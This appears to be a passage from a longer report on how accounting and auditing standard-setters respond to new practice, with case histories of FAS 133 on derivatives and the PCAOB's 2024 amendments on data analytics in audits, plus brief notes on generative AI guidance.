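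Original cost is a reasonable way to value some assets. If a company buys a bond for $100 and holds it until the borrower repays $100, any change in the bond's value along the way reverses by the end. The FASB argued that this reasoning fails for a swap, because a swap often costs nothing at the start and the company can settle or sell it at any time at its current value.

Two earlier standards covered some derivatives. FAS 52 (1981) dealt with currency forwards and FAS 80 (1984) with exchange-traded futures. Neither covered swaps, so companies argued by analogy from whichever rule seemed closest and often reached different answers. The two standards were also inconsistent with each other. A company hedging a price it expected to pay the next year might get favourable accounting treatment if it used an interest-rate future but not if it used a currency forward.

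### Disclosure first

In 1985 the SEC noticed that the accounts of savings and loans, and of many other companies, did not reflect how exposed they were to interest rates and exchange rates. It asked the FASB to study the problem. The board added a project covering every kind of financial instrument to its agenda and began with disclosure. Telling companies to describe their derivatives in the notes to the accounts was much easier than deciding how derivatives should affect profit.

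For a large company with a calendar financial year, the swap would have come into view in stages.

| Accounts for | New rule | What a reader could learn about the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 and earlier | No general rule | Possibly nothing |
| 1990 | FAS 105, issued March 1990 | In the notes: a $100 million notional amount, its terms and the credit risk |
| 1992 | FAS 107, issued December 1991 | In the notes: a market value of about $4.2 million |
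| 1994 | FAS 119, issued October 1994 | In the notes: why the company holds it |
| 2001 | FAS 133, issued June 1998 | On the balance sheet: an asset of about $4.2 million |

So a careful reader had the most important number about nine years before it reached the balance sheet, which counts in favour of stopgaps. But because of them, opponents of the final standard could later argue that disclosure in the notes was already enough.

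The board turned to the accounting itself in January 1992 and published tentative conclusions in June 1993. By the time it issued an exposure draft in June 1996, it had held 100 public meetings on derivatives, 74 of them board meetings.

### Did the losses of 1994 speed things up?

The market had grown enormously in the meantime. By the industry's own count, outstanding swaps totaled less than $1 trillion in 1987. In *FASB's Proposed Accounting Rules for Derivative Financial Contracts*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, SEC chairman Levitt (1997) put the notional amount of all derivatives worldwide at $69.9 trillion at the end of 1995. The American share was $23.7 trillion, more than three times the country's annual output. Notional totals exaggerate the money at stake, since the swap above would add $100 million to them but was worth only $4.2 million. They still give a rough idea of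 how common these contracts had become.

In 1994 interest rates rose sharply and a series of large losses became public. Procter & Gamble lost $157 million and Gibson Greetings lost $20 million. In December, Orange County, California, filed for bankruptcy after its investment fund lost about $1.6 billion. Levitt told Congress that the losses were troubling less for their size than because they surprised everyone, including professional analysts.

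The case for FAS 133 relied heavily on these losses, although the standard would have done little about several of them. Another board writes the standards for state and local governments, so the FASB had no say over Orange County's accounts. Levitt's testimony also included a newspaper's list of eight company losses totalling about $2.2 billion. More than four-fifths of that sum belonged to Showa Shell, a Japanese oil company, and Codelco, a Chilean copper producer, neither of which the FASB's standards would usually cover. The standards did cover Procter & Gamble, but it signed the swap behind most of its loss in November 1993 and announced the loss in April 1994, so quarterly accounts at market value could hardly have warned shareholders much sooner. Shareholders might have learned more from a plain note stating that the company was placing large bets on interest rates, and FAS 119 called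 for something close to that.

The losses led the SEC, members of Congress and others to urge the FASB to hurry, and in May 1994 the General Accounting Office told it to proceed "expeditiously" to a draft. The draft took another 25 months. Before the losses, the board had gone from its first discussions to tentative conclusions in 17 months. It then took three years to turn those conclusions into the draft.

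FAS 119, which took only ten months, is the standard that the losses are most likely to have sped up, but the dates fit poorly. In December 1993, after Showa Shell's loss became public but before most of the headlines, the FASB decided to put some of its effort into better disclosure. That decision may also have slowed the main project by taking staff away from it.

The losses probably mattered more late in the process, when opponents tried to stop the standard. In his *April 8, 1997 Letter to Treasury Secretary Robert E. Rubin*, Dingell (1997), the senior Democrat on the House Commerce Committee, recalled why Congress had not given regulators broad new powers over derivatives. It had relied on a list, which regulators sent in October 1994, of about 80 actions that they and others had taken or planned. Better accounting was one of the areas the regulators stressed. The SEC had resisted calls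 to restrict derivatives and had offered better information instead, so letting the accounting standard fail would have been awkward for it.

The FASB opened the project eight years before Procter & Gamble's loss, so the scandal did not prompt it. Financial failure was still part of the background, since savings and loans were already in trouble when the SEC raised the matter in 1985. Judging by the dates, the 1994 losses changed the project's publicity and politics much more than its pace.

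### Hedge accounting

Most of the fighting and complexity came from a special treatment called hedge accounting. A hedge is a position a company takes to offset a risk it already has. The swap above is a hedge because the company's gains on it make up for the extra interest on its loan.

If the swap goes on the balance sheet at $4.2 million, standard setters must also decide when that gain counts as profit. The company signed the swap to hold its borrowing cost at 5%, and in cash terms it succeeded. But if the whole gain counts as profit at once, the reported borrowing cost, net of gains on the swap, would be very low in the first year and above 5% afterwards.

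| Year | Loan interest ($m) | Swap gain counted in profit ($m) | Net cost without hedge accounting ($m) | Net cost with hedge accounting ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 4.47 | 1.53 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 0.21 | 5.79 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 6.00 | 0.16 | 5.84 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 0.11 | 5.89 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 6.00 | 0.06 | 5.94 | 5.00 |

The later gains arise because each payment grows in value as it comes nearer. The net cost over five years is $25 million with or without hedge accounting, apart from rounding, and only the timing changes. Under FAS 133, this is a cash flow hedge. The company first records the $4.2 million in "other comprehensive income", a part of shareholders' equity outside profit, and moves it into profit year by year as it pays the interest.

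In a fair value hedge, by contrast, the company protects the value of something it already owns or owes. It counts changes in the value of both the hedge and the protected item in profit straight away, so that they offset each other. In one of the FASB's illustrations, a forward contract loses $1,500 while the inventory it protects gains $1,400. The remaining $100 loss stays in profit, so a reader can see that the hedge was slightly imperfect.

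Without limits on what counts as a hedge, a company could call any losing bet a hedge and keep the loss out of profit. FAS 133 therefore requires the company to identify and document the hedge at the start, choose a method for testing it, and expect it to closely offset the risk it covers. Some hedges that sound sensible don't qualify. For example, a US manufacturer with no exports might worry that a weak yen will help its Japanese competitors, and buy a currency contract that pays out if the yen falls. The link between the yen and the manufacturer's own sales is too loose for the contract to qualify.

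Each limit raised further questions. Banks often manage the risk on thousands of different loans as a single pool, but FAS 133 did not let them treat a pool of dissimilar items as the hedged item. The FASB also worried that companies would hide derivatives inside other contracts, so it required them to account for some of these derivatives separately. If an American company agrees to buy corn from a local supplier and pay in yen, it must account separately for the currency swap in the deal. If it leases property from a Japanese owner and pays in yen, it does not have to, because the yen is the owner's currency. If it paid the same owner in drachmas, the requirement would apply again, unless the property were in Greece.

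The FASB thought it would be simpler for companies to carry every financial instrument at market value. Changes in the value of the loan and the swap would then offset each other, and existing instruments would not need hedge accounting. This was the board's long-term aim, but in 1998 it had far too little support for it. *Accounting for Derivatives*, an overview from the website FAS133.com, called the standard "a halfway house", which explains much of its difficulty.

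### The campaign against the standard

About 300 organisations and individuals responded to the 1996 exposure draft. Banks led the opposition, joined by many large companies. On 31 July 1997 senior executives of 22 companies, including Chase Manhattan, Goldman Sachs and AIG, asked the FASB to slow down and publish its revised proposal for full public comment, according to American Banker's *FASB Rebuffs Business Elite Urging Delay Of Risk Rule*. They complained that costly new rules would arrive just as companies were repairing their computers for the year 2000 and preparing for the euro. The FASB's new chairman, Edmund Jenkins, replied that the letter contained nothing new.

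Opponents' main objection to reporting derivatives at market value was that profits would swing for no good reason. A bank that holds its loans at cost and its swaps at market value will report gains and losses on only half of a matched position. Oxley (1997), a Republican congressman, wrote to the FASB that careful companies that hedged might then report bigger swings than competitors that didn't, which would reward companies for not hedging.

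Levitt answered that the swings already existed but were left out of the accounts, and that hedge accounting would keep an effective hedge from disturbing profit. He also cited a 1995 survey in which 42% of responding companies called managing fluctuations in reported earnings the most important aim of their hedging. Those companies were bound to dislike a rule that exposed the fluctuations, whatever its merits.

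The FASB replied with an example of two banks, each with $10 billion of floating-rate loans and $9 billion of fixed-rate debt. Bank A takes out a swap that pays off if rates fall, and Bank B does not. Rates fall, and Bank A's swap is now worth $1 billion. Under the old practice, the two balance sheets stay identical, which is wrong. Under FAS 133, Bank A's equity doubles to $2 billion, while Bank B's stays at $1 billion.

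The example proves less than the FASB wanted. Falling rates also make fixed-rate debt more of a burden, because the bank keeps paying the old, higher rate. If the debt lasts about as long as the swap, Bank B has in fact lost close to $1 billion and Bank A has roughly broken even. FAS 133 gets the difference between the banks right but each bank's result wrong, because the debt stays at cost. The critics had a point about mixing two kinds of measurement, but they wanted to go back to leaving the swap out, which got the difference wrong as well.

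Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, proposed a more serious alternative in a letter also dated 31 July 1997, reported in American Banker's *Greenspan slams stricter derivatives accounting*. Companies would keep their main accounts at historical cost and add a supplementary statement of market values, which only the larger market participants would have to provide at first. He thought the FASB's plan might discourage prudent risk management and in places mislead readers.

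Jenkins replied that this would give investors less information than the FASB's approach, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Derivatives at Final Hurdle—Maybe* (1997). Levitt argued that good disclosure does not cure bad accounting. He described an investor who sees a profit of $250 million, then finds $100 million of unrealised derivative losses in the notes and cannot tell whether they come from a hedge or a gamble. The example is weak, since better notes could disclose which it was. His stronger argument was that the existing rules treated similar contracts differently, and a supplementary statement would have left those rules in place for the main accounts. Greenspan's plan would also have added little for companies that already reported market values in their notes under FAS 107.

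Companies were divided. General Motors supported the revised standard, and General Electric's treasurer dismissed the calls for another round of comment as "the time-tested tactic of delay". The Securities Industry Association, the trade body for brokers and dealers, had criticised the first draft, and in April 1997 it backed a Senate subcommittee report that recommended another round. By August, in a letter titled *Matters Discussed at the July 15, 1997 FASAC Meeting* (1997), it congratulated the board on its revisions and accepted its refusal to start the comment process again. It asked only for 90 days to read the new text instead of 45. It also urged the FASB to keep moving towards market values for all instruments held by active participants in the capital markets. Dealers already carried their positions at market value, so the standard would cost them little and might put their rivals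 on the same footing.

The opponents with the most to lose went to Congress. After a Senate hearing in March 1997, Gramm (1997), the Texas senator who chaired the securities subcommittee, wrote to the FASB that there had been little evidence of support for its proposal. Beresford (1997), then the FASB's chairman, answered within days that most of the witnesses had already sent the board the same comments and that the board had since changed many of its conclusions. Two more hearings followed in October. The American Bankers Association's witness called the proposal "a very ugly duckling", according to *Squaring Off on Derivatives* (Journal of Accountancy, 1997).

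Late in 1997 Senator Lauch Faircloth introduced a bill, S 1560, to exempt banks from the FASB's derivatives rules unless their own regulators certified them. One of those regulators, the Federal Reserve, opposed the standard, so the bill would have let a critic block the rules for banks. Faircloth complained that the FASB had worked too closely with the SEC (American Banker, *Senator Seeks to Exempt Banks From Derivatives Reporting Rule*). In the House, Richard Baker introduced a bill that would have let courts review FASB standards.

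Accountants and investors took the FASB's side. The AICPA wrote that even one such intervention would be a long step towards government standard setting, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Derivatives* (1998). American Banker's *Analysts Group Urges End to Derivatives Bill* reported that the Boston Security Analysts Society reminded Faircloth that Congress had once legislated easier accounting for savings and loans, with disastrous results. Neither bill became law.

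### What the opponents got

The board kept its central rule that every derivative goes on the balance sheet at market value, but it made concessions on hedge accounting and effective dates.

The most important concession changed which gains and losses a company had to compare. Suppose a company holds a bond and uses a swap to protect it against changes in interest rates. Rising rates reduce the bond's value by $4 million, while an improvement in the borrower's finances adds $3 million. The swap gains $4 million. Under the 1996 draft, the company would have compared that gain with the bond's overall fall of $1 million, making an effective interest-rate hedge appear ineffective. The revised text let the company compare the gain with only the $4 million loss caused by interest rates, the risk it was hedging.

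The board also dropped fixed tests of effectiveness and let companies judge a hedge, within reason, by their own stated approach to risk. Gains and losses on a cash flow hedge would affect profit only when the hedged payment did. The board also removed a requirement in FAS 80 that a company show that a hedge reduced the risk of the whole business. Companies had complained that this was very difficult and expensive to do.

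It is harder to say who brought about these changes. Beresford told Gramm in March 1997 that the board had already moved on many points, mostly in the direction that a majority of its comment letters suggested. That was before the summer's letters and the autumn's hearings, so the ordinary comment process had probably produced most of the changes. The politicians seem to have had more influence on the dates. In October 1997 Baker and 22 colleagues asked the FASB to delay the standard until 1 January 2000, as American Banker reported in *FASB Chairman Takes More Knocks for Rule On Derivatives Reports*. Jenkins had planned to finish the text by the end of 1997 and have the standard take effect a year earlier than they asked. The board finished in June 1998, and its effective date worked out at 1 January 2000 for companies with a calendar financial year. In 1999 it delayed the date by another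 year.

| Lag | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention lag | Wide use of swaps, 1982 to 1985, to May 1986 | 1 to 4 years |
| Drafting lag | May 1986 to June 1998 | About 12 years |
| Application lag | June 1998 to January 2001 | About 2½ years |

Derivatives had been in wide use for 15 to 19 years before the FASB's rule on them became mandatory, though the date when wide use began is an estimate. The FASB put derivatives on its agenda early because the SEC pushed it to, but it then needed years to find a rule that several hostile industries would tolerate. In the software cases, by contrast, the boards took a long time to notice a problem and then wrote the rule in two or three years.

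Counting from 1986 makes the attention lag look shorter than it was, though, because that project covered all financial instruments and the board did not start deliberating on derivatives themselves until January 1992. Counting from 1992, the attention lag is 6 to 10 years and the drafting lag is about six and a half, while the total is unchanged. The stopgap standards came much faster. FAS 105 took under four years from the opening of the project, and FAS 107 took under six.

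### Questions after the vote

The FASB knew that companies would struggle with the standard, so it set up a Derivatives Implementation Group to help its staff answer practical questions. The staff wrote up each question with an answer, the board discussed it in public, and the staff published it if the members did not object. The group did this until April 2001. The answers were the staff's views, not official positions of the FASB, according to the board's explanation, which is copied in a blog post, *FASB Lunched Statement 133* (2007).

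In practice the answers became part of the rule, because auditors had no better guidance on disputed hedges. The method fixed problems quickly and without another long campaign, but much of what companies had to do appeared only after the vote. The board turned some of the answers into formal amendments, one set in June 2000, before most companies had started to apply the standard, and another in April 2003, in FAS 149.

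By the test of few early corrections, FAS 133 did badly. It had a postponement and two rounds of substantial amendment within five years.

Companies complained loudly about the work of complying with FAS 133. GlobalCapital's *Demystifying FAS 133* reported substantial confusion and expense, especially among companies that used derivatives only as hedges. In the Journal of Accountancy, Hwang and Patouhas ranked the standard among the FASB's most complex. But the complaints combined the burden of compliance with the loss of earnings smoothing, and making smoothing harder was close to the standard's purpose. A treasury consultant told CFO magazine both that the standard looked uglier the closer one got and that companies would find it much harder to smooth out their earnings.

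The FASB accepted that many companies would have to pay once to change their systems. It denied that the new rules were more complex, arguing that companies had previously had to piece together an answer from conflicting sources. The board suggested that some companies remembered the old rules as simple because they had not followed them properly. It also pointed out that companies had asked for the awkward treatment of cash flow hedges. This last point is fair, because companies wanted to keep gains and losses out of profit until it suited their hedging plans, and any rule that allows this has to define when it is allowed. But the FASB had no good figures for either costs or benefits, so its claim that the benefits were larger rests on judgement.

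The strongest evidence that the complexity did harm comes from Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, two mortgage companies created by Congress. Both held huge numbers of swaps. In 2003 Freddie Mac admitted that it had understated its past profits by about $5 billion, partly through its handling of derivatives. *FASB Derivative Accounting Standards*, the record of a House subcommittee hearing that year, includes a Congressional Research Service report on the company's troubles. In December 2004 the SEC's staff told Fannie Mae that its hedge accounting did not comply with FAS 133, and the company later cut its reported past profits by $6.3 billion, largely because of derivatives.

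Freddie Mac's errors moved profit into later years and made its growth look steadier, which is hard to attribute to confusion. These cases may therefore not prove that even companies with large specialist staffs could not apply the rule. Because the rule set conditions for hedge accounting, the people checking both companies could point to the ones they had broken.

The FASB kept returning to hedge accounting. In October 2008 its staff were reviewing comment letters on another proposal to simplify it, according to the IASB's *Comment letter analysis* (2008). The board did not adopt that proposal in its original form. In 2016 Financial Executives International, an association of senior finance managers, welcomed a narrower proposal and asked the board to plan a second phase that would open hedge accounting to more risk management strategies. The FASB issued the narrower changes in August 2017,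 nineteen years after the original standard.

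## Case history: data analytics in audits

Auditors have usually checked a sample of a client's transactions, because checking all of them would take too long. Over the past fifteen years or so, companies have moved more of their records into integrated computer systems, and auditors have bought or built software that can go through every transaction in an account. Auditors call this data analytics, and the PCAOB calls it technology-assisted analysis. In June 2024 the PCAOB amended two of its standards to cover it. The change counts as anticipatory because no public failure forced it.

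### From sixty sales to a million

Suppose a wholesaler records one million lines of sales in a year. An auditor might pick 60 lines at random and compare each with the customer's order and the shipping record. If all 60 agree, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the lines are wrong. Nearly 50,000 lines could still be wrong, so auditors also check large items, test the client's controls and write to customers.

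With software, the auditor can match all one million lines to the orders and shipping records. If 995,000 lines agree on quantity, price and date, and 5,000, or 0.5%, do not, the random sample of 60 lines would probably have missed the problem, since the chance of drawing none of the 5,000 is 0.995⁶⁰, or 74%.

The auditor now has too many leads instead of too few. At 20 minutes each, the exceptions would take one person most of a working year. Suppose they turn out to have these causes:

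| Cause of the mismatch | Lines | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier logged the shipment a day after the invoice | 3,200 | $640,000 |
| Exchange rate moved between order and invoice | 1,300 | $260,000 |
| Goods went out in two parts | 400 | $80,000 |
| No shipping record, and an invoice from the last three days of the year | 100 | $3,000,000 |

If an error of $1 million would mislead investors, the 100 lines with no shipping record matter far more than the rest. They make up 0.01% of the lines but 1.5% of the sales, and somebody may have invented them to improve the year's figures. A random sample of 60 lines would have had less than a 1% chance of including one. But auditors often give larger amounts a proportionally larger chance of selection, which would have raised the odds to about 60%. Good sampling therefore performs closer to the software than the raw numbers suggest, though here it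 would still miss the suspect sales about 40% of the time.

### What the older standards left open

The PCAOB adopted its standards on audit evidence (AS 1105) and on responding to risk (AS 2301) in 2010. It intended them to work for audits that used information technology, but the wholesaler's auditor would have had trouble applying them in several places.

One difficulty was classifying tests done with data analytics. An auditor who identifies a significant risk, such as invented sales, has to perform tests of details, which examine individual items. Analytical procedures alone, which compare recorded amounts with what the auditor would expect, are not enough. According to the PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024), the older standards described analytical procedures but not tests of details, and the similar name "data analytics" left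 auditors unsure which category their software fell into. Some auditors duplicated work as a precaution. In a survey that the PCAOB cites, Austin and colleagues found US auditors performing tests of details both with analytics and without.

Auditors also lacked instructions for handling the 5,000 exceptions. The standards explained how to plan a sample and evaluate the errors in it, but gave no specific guidance on exceptions found by testing a whole account. Firms asked the PCAOB whether they had to investigate every exception or could sample them, and whether they needed to do more work if a run found no exceptions.

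The most serious gap was that the older standards had no specific requirement for testing information that a company had received from outsiders and passed on to the auditor, such as a customer's order or a carrier's record, although the company could have altered it. They required auditors to test only information that the company had produced itself. All three of the wholesaler's files come from the wholesaler, so a dishonest manager who invents a sale can also invent the order and the shipping record, and the software will report a perfect match. The PCAOB's investor advisory group had warned that auditors might rely too heavily on company data.

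The PCAOB supported its case with findings from its inspection reviews for 2020, 2021 and 2022. Inspectors had found audits in which firms used these tools but did not properly assess the client's information or follow up the items the software had picked out. The PCAOB's release gives no count of these failures, so readers cannot tell whether they were common. The findings are also weaker support for new rules than they seem, because inspectors can fault a firm only for breaking an existing standard. The 2010 standards therefore already required the work these firms failed to do, though clearer wording might still have helped firms that had not worked out how the old requirements applied to new tools.

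### The 2024 amendments

AS 2301 now describes a test of details as work on the items in an account, such as the date or amount of a transaction. The wholesaler's match would normally fit that description. The PCAOB had proposed to contrast tests of details with analytical procedures, but dropped the contrast after commenters, mostly audit firms, objected. Some pointed out that software can also carry out parts of an analytical procedure line by line.

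An auditor may use one run of the software for several purposes, such as finding risks and testing for errors, if it achieves each of them. When a test of details turns up items that need investigation, the auditor must determine whether those items, individually or together, point to misstatements or weak controls. The auditor may group items where that makes sense. The PCAOB's example is differences between invoices and payments that come from exchange rates, where the customer contracts permit them and the company has accounted for them correctly. The wholesaler's auditor could group the 1,300 currency differences this way, but would have to examine the 100 missing shipments much more closely.

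The board declined to say that a test with no exceptions is enough evidence on its own. In its example, which is close to the wholesaler's case, an auditor who matches quantities invoiced to quantities shipped may still need to examine a sample of information from outside the company, such as purchase orders and cash receipts.

The board also rejected several larger changes. It decided against a separate standard on technology-assisted analysis because that would repeat much of what the general standards already required. The AICPA had issued a separate computer standard, SAS 3, and merged it into its general standards within ten years. The board did not define technology-assisted analysis as a new type of procedure because the meaning of such terms changes as technology changes. An investor group wanted the board to require auditors to use certain kinds of software, but other commenters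 warned that this would hurt smaller firms, and the board left the choice to auditors.

Because auditors don't have to use the tools, the PCAOB expected both the benefits and the costs of the amendments to be "relatively modest". It had little data, so its economic analysis relies mostly on reasoning. It argued that vague standards can lead cautious auditors to avoid tools that would give better evidence, and lead others to trust a tool's output too much. Some commenters replied that the costs would not be modest, because tools and training go out of date and firms have to keep paying for new ones. The board answered that firms would spend this money only if they thought it worthwhile. That is a fair answer for software, but not for the extra checks on outside information, which applied whether or not a firm had bought new tools.

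### Dating the delay

Surveys suggest that wide use of data analytics in audits began roughly between 2016 and 2018. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which writes UK auditing standards and inspects the largest audits, found analytics less common in audits of 2015 accounts than the market might expect. In a 2016 survey by CPA Canada, the Canadian accounting body, 63% of respondents from large firms and 39% from smaller ones had used analytics. Eilifsen and colleagues surveyed Norwegian auditors in about 2017 and found that most still treated analytics as supplementary evidence.

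The PCAOB started a research project on data and technology in 2017 and proposed the amendments on 26 June 2023. It adopted them on 12 June 2024, and the SEC approved them on 20 August. The amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

| Starting date | Years to adoption (June 2024) | Years to mandatory use (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Older standards, 2010 | 14 | 15 |
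| Wide use, 2016 to 2018 | 6 to 8 | 8 to 10 |
| Research project, 2017 | About 7 | More than 8 |
| Proposal, June 2023 | 1 | 2½ |

The subject moved onto the standard-setting agenda sometime between 2017 and the proposal. If it moved just before the proposal, the attention lag was 5½ to 7½ years and the drafting lag was one year. If it moved earlier, the attention lag was shorter and the drafting lag was longer by the same amount. The application lag was 18 months, including ten weeks for SEC approval.

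For a company whose financial year is the calendar year, the first audit under the amendments covers 2026, and the auditor will sign it in early 2027. It is too soon to know whether audits have improved.

### The dispute over paragraph .10A

The amendment on outside information, paragraph .10A of AS 1105, caused nearly all the trouble. It covers electronic information that a company receives from an outside source and gives to its auditor. The auditor must understand where the information came from and what the company did with it, and must either test whether the company modified it or test the controls over how the company received, kept and processed it.

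The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the firms that audit US listed companies, objected in July 2024. Its *Comment Letter to the SEC re Technology-Assisted Analysis Amendments* (2024) argued that the paragraph seemed to treat all outside information as equally likely to have been altered. For the wholesaler, that could mean checking a million orders against the customers' originals. The Center also saw a conflict with an older paragraph, under which auditors are not expected to be experts in authenticating documents and have to do extra work only when something looks wrong. It supported the amendments if the PCAOB meant auditors to judge the risk, but said that otherwise the board had underestimated the cost.

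Five of the six comment letters to the SEC raised this problem. The SEC replied in *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of Amendments* (2024) that the concerns "may be misplaced" because the PCAOB had not prescribed how much testing auditors should do, but it still encouraged the PCAOB to publish guidance. Commissioner Hester Peirce warned that the standard "could be very expensive".

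Eleven months later the guidance had not appeared. The Center for Audit Quality (2025) asked the PCAOB to delay only paragraph .10A of the amendments, by a year. It reported that PCAOB staff had discussed examples with the firms, but argued that firms and inspectors needed public, written answers.

The PCAOB kept the effective date but relaxed the rule. Its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), issued on 18 September, lets auditors skip the separate testing if there is "no more than a remote possibility" that someone has modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable. The board promised that its inspectors and enforcement staff would not treat the missing test as a breach. Its staff published examples on 1 October (PCAOB, 2025), eleven weeks before the paragraph took effect. The Center for Audit Quality (2025) welcomed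 the examples.

The result is sensible for ordinary cases. If customers' orders reach the wholesaler through a data link that no employee can edit, checking them against the originals would waste money, but if sales staff can change the orders, the auditor still has to test. The weakness is that the auditor's view of the risk depends partly on the company's own account of how it handles the data, and a dishonest manager would make that account reassuring. The text of the paragraph has not changed, and the policy statement covers only the PCAOB's own inspections and enforcement, so an investor suing an audit firm could still cite the paragraph.

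Some of this trouble came from how the board drafted the paragraph. The 2023 proposal would have required auditors to test the company's procedures or the controls over them. Commenters complained that this seemed to make tests of controls compulsory, so the board rewrote the paragraph to let auditors test the information directly. The PCAOB considered the new version substantially the same as the old one, but the Center for Audit Quality considered it significantly different. The board adopted the new wording without a second round of public comment, so outsiders first responded to it at the SEC, when it was too late to edit the text. A second proposal might have taken several more months, but without one the firms still spent more than a year arguing over the paragraph.

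### The IAASB's longer route

The IAASB, which writes the international auditing standards, started earlier but will finish later. It set up a Data Analytics Working Group in 2015 and asked auditors and regulators for their views in 2016. The first new standard to deal with the subject was ISA 315 (Revised 2019), on identifying risks, which explains how auditors can use what the IAASB calls automated tools and techniques. It left open how far the output of those tools counts as evidence, a question that belongs in ISA 500, the standard on audit evidence.

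The IAASB opened a formal project on ISA 500 in December 2020 and published a draft in October 2022. According to the IAASB's *Technology Catalog of Issues* (2026), the comment letters contained a great deal about technology, including requests to clarify technology-related terms. The board did not finalise that draft and decided to revise ISA 500 together with the standards on responding to risk and on analytical procedures. The IAASB (2026) released the new drafts on 5 August, with a definition of audit evidence revised to suit digital records. Comments are due by 15 December 2026, and the board's work plan targets the last quarter of 2027 for the final standards.

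| Lag | PCAOB, 2024 amendments | IAASB, ISA 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention lag | At most 5½ to 7½ years | 3 to 5 years |
| Drafting lag | At least 1 year | 7 years, if the board meets its target |
| Application lag | 18 months | Not yet known |

If the IAASB meets its target, its final text will come more than three years after the PCAOB's. The PCAOB put off a formal project and then made a narrow change quickly. The IAASB opened its project sooner but took on the much bigger job of rewriting three connected standards at once. That should leave fewer contradictions between the standards, but auditors outside the United States will have waited about ten to twelve years after data analytics came into wide use for a final text on evidence.

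### Too slow, or right to wait?

There is a good case that the boards were too slow. By January 2017 the FRC had published a review of how auditors used analytics, and the questions about evidence were already familiar. The PCAOB then took more than six years to propose two new paragraphs and some edits to existing ones. In the meantime, uncertainty led some auditors to run tests in both forms, and Salijeni and colleagues found some in the UK and EU who were reluctant to use analytics because the standards did not specifically address them.

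Other evidence suggests that the general principles were working well enough. Respondents to the Canadian survey did not commonly name regulation as an obstacle. Use of the tools kept growing without new rules. According to the PCAOB, the six largest networks in the United States reported an average of about 13 tools per firm in 2018 and about 18 in 2023. Several of the large networks had written their own instructions on questions the standards left open. PCAOB staff also addressed some of these questions, confirming in May 2020 that one procedure could serve several purposes and publishing guidance in October 2021 on evidence from outside sources. If the board was right that the amendments would have modest effects, the harm from waiting a few years for them was also modest.

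The PCAOB could have written most of its principles in 2017, because they hardly mention tools. This weakens the defense that waiting saved the boards from bad rules. A 2017 rule written around particular tools would have aged badly, because some firms have since merged or replaced theirs, but the PCAOB didn't write that kind of rule. Waiting also didn't spare the board from revisions, because it had to soften paragraph .10A before anyone had applied it.

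The two arguments fit different parts of the amendments. The older principles already pointed to the right answer on what counts as a test of details and how to follow up exceptions, and staff guidance would have settled most doubts. But the older standards had a gap in their treatment of outside information that passes through the client's hands, and a dishonest company could have exploited it throughout the wait. No study has counted the audits that went wrong because of this gap, so the harm could have been anywhere from negligible to serious.

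### Generative AI

The 2024 amendments leave out artificial intelligence. That was understandable when the board was drafting them, because fewer than 7% of the large networks' tools in 2023 used AI, blockchain or robotic process automation. Generative AI was only beginning to enter audit work. Going Concern reported in *The PCAOB Asked Big Firms How They're Using Generative AI* that some firms let staff use it for administrative documents and first drafts of memos. According to a summary of the same PCAOB research by CalCPA, the California accountants' society, firms had barely started to use the technology to test accounts, and most did not think existing standards hindered its use.

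Since then, demand for guidance has grown. When the PCAOB asked for views on its priorities in March 2026, it received 71 letters, and clear guidance on the practical use of AI was among the main themes (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB Unveils Draft Strategic Plan for 2026-2030, Seeks Public Feedback*). The PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*).

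The boards have responded mainly with guidance:

- At the PCAOB, data and technology is still a research project after nine years. Its staff plan guidance on the use of "super intelligence" by companies and auditors, but have not yet issued it, according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*.
- The IAASB is publishing four guides on applying its quality management standards to AI tools. The first is out, and the rest should appear by August 2027. They add no new requirements, as the IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* makes clear.
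- The FRC published guidance in June 2025 that gave an example of an AI tool in an audit and advice on documenting such tools, again without new requirements. In a review published at the same time, it found that the largest firms were not formally monitoring how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.
- The AICPA, which still writes the standards for most private company audits, is considering guidance on generative AI and on AI agents, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*.

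Existing rules cover some of this. Suppose the wholesaler's auditor gives the 5,000 exceptions to an AI tool, which sorts them by cause and drafts an explanation for each. Under the 2024 amendments, the auditor still has to determine whether the exceptions indicate errors or weak controls. The audit file must also let an experienced outsider understand what the auditor did and why. But the PCAOB has not said how many explanations a person must check, or whether the tool's explanations count as evidence or only as leads. If the tool wrongly puts the 100 missing shipments among the 3,200 late ones, an auditor who reads only a random sample of its explanations could miss $3 million of false sales, as could an auditor who sampled the original sales.

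## Studies across many standards: time taken and industry influence

The most troublesome projects also produce the most documents, so case histories may give a distorted picture of how boards usually work. Researchers have therefore also studied dozens or hundreds of standards at a time, recording who asked for them, how board members voted and how share prices moved. Much of this work concerns the influence of industry, meaning the companies that follow the standards and the audit firms that check their compliance.

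Arguments about industry influence often fail to distinguish three claims: that industry slows standards down, that it weakens them, and that it supplies knowledge the boards need. One episode can support all three. Companies that objected to the FASB's 1996 draft on derivatives took up the board's time, won easier tests for hedges, and made a valid criticism of the original tests. But the claims need different evidence and lead to different advice. For example, if industry mainly supplies knowledge, shutting it out would make standards worse.

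### How long projects take

*How does the FASB make decisions?* (Jiang, Wang and Wangerin, 2018) covers 211 standards that the FASB issued between 1973 and 2014. Their average duration would mean little because they differ so much in size. FAS 137, issued in 1999, did little except postpone FAS 133 by a year, yet it would count as much in the average as FAS 133, which took twelve years.

Lugo (2022) reports in *How Long Will it Take to Develop Crypto Accounting Rules?* that FASB projects can take as long as 15 years. Ray Pfeiffer, an accounting professor and former FASB staff member, told Lugo that the staff can find a reasonable answer fairly quickly, and that all the delays come after the board publishes its proposal. But the derivatives project took ten years to reach its 1996 exposure draft and only two more to finish.

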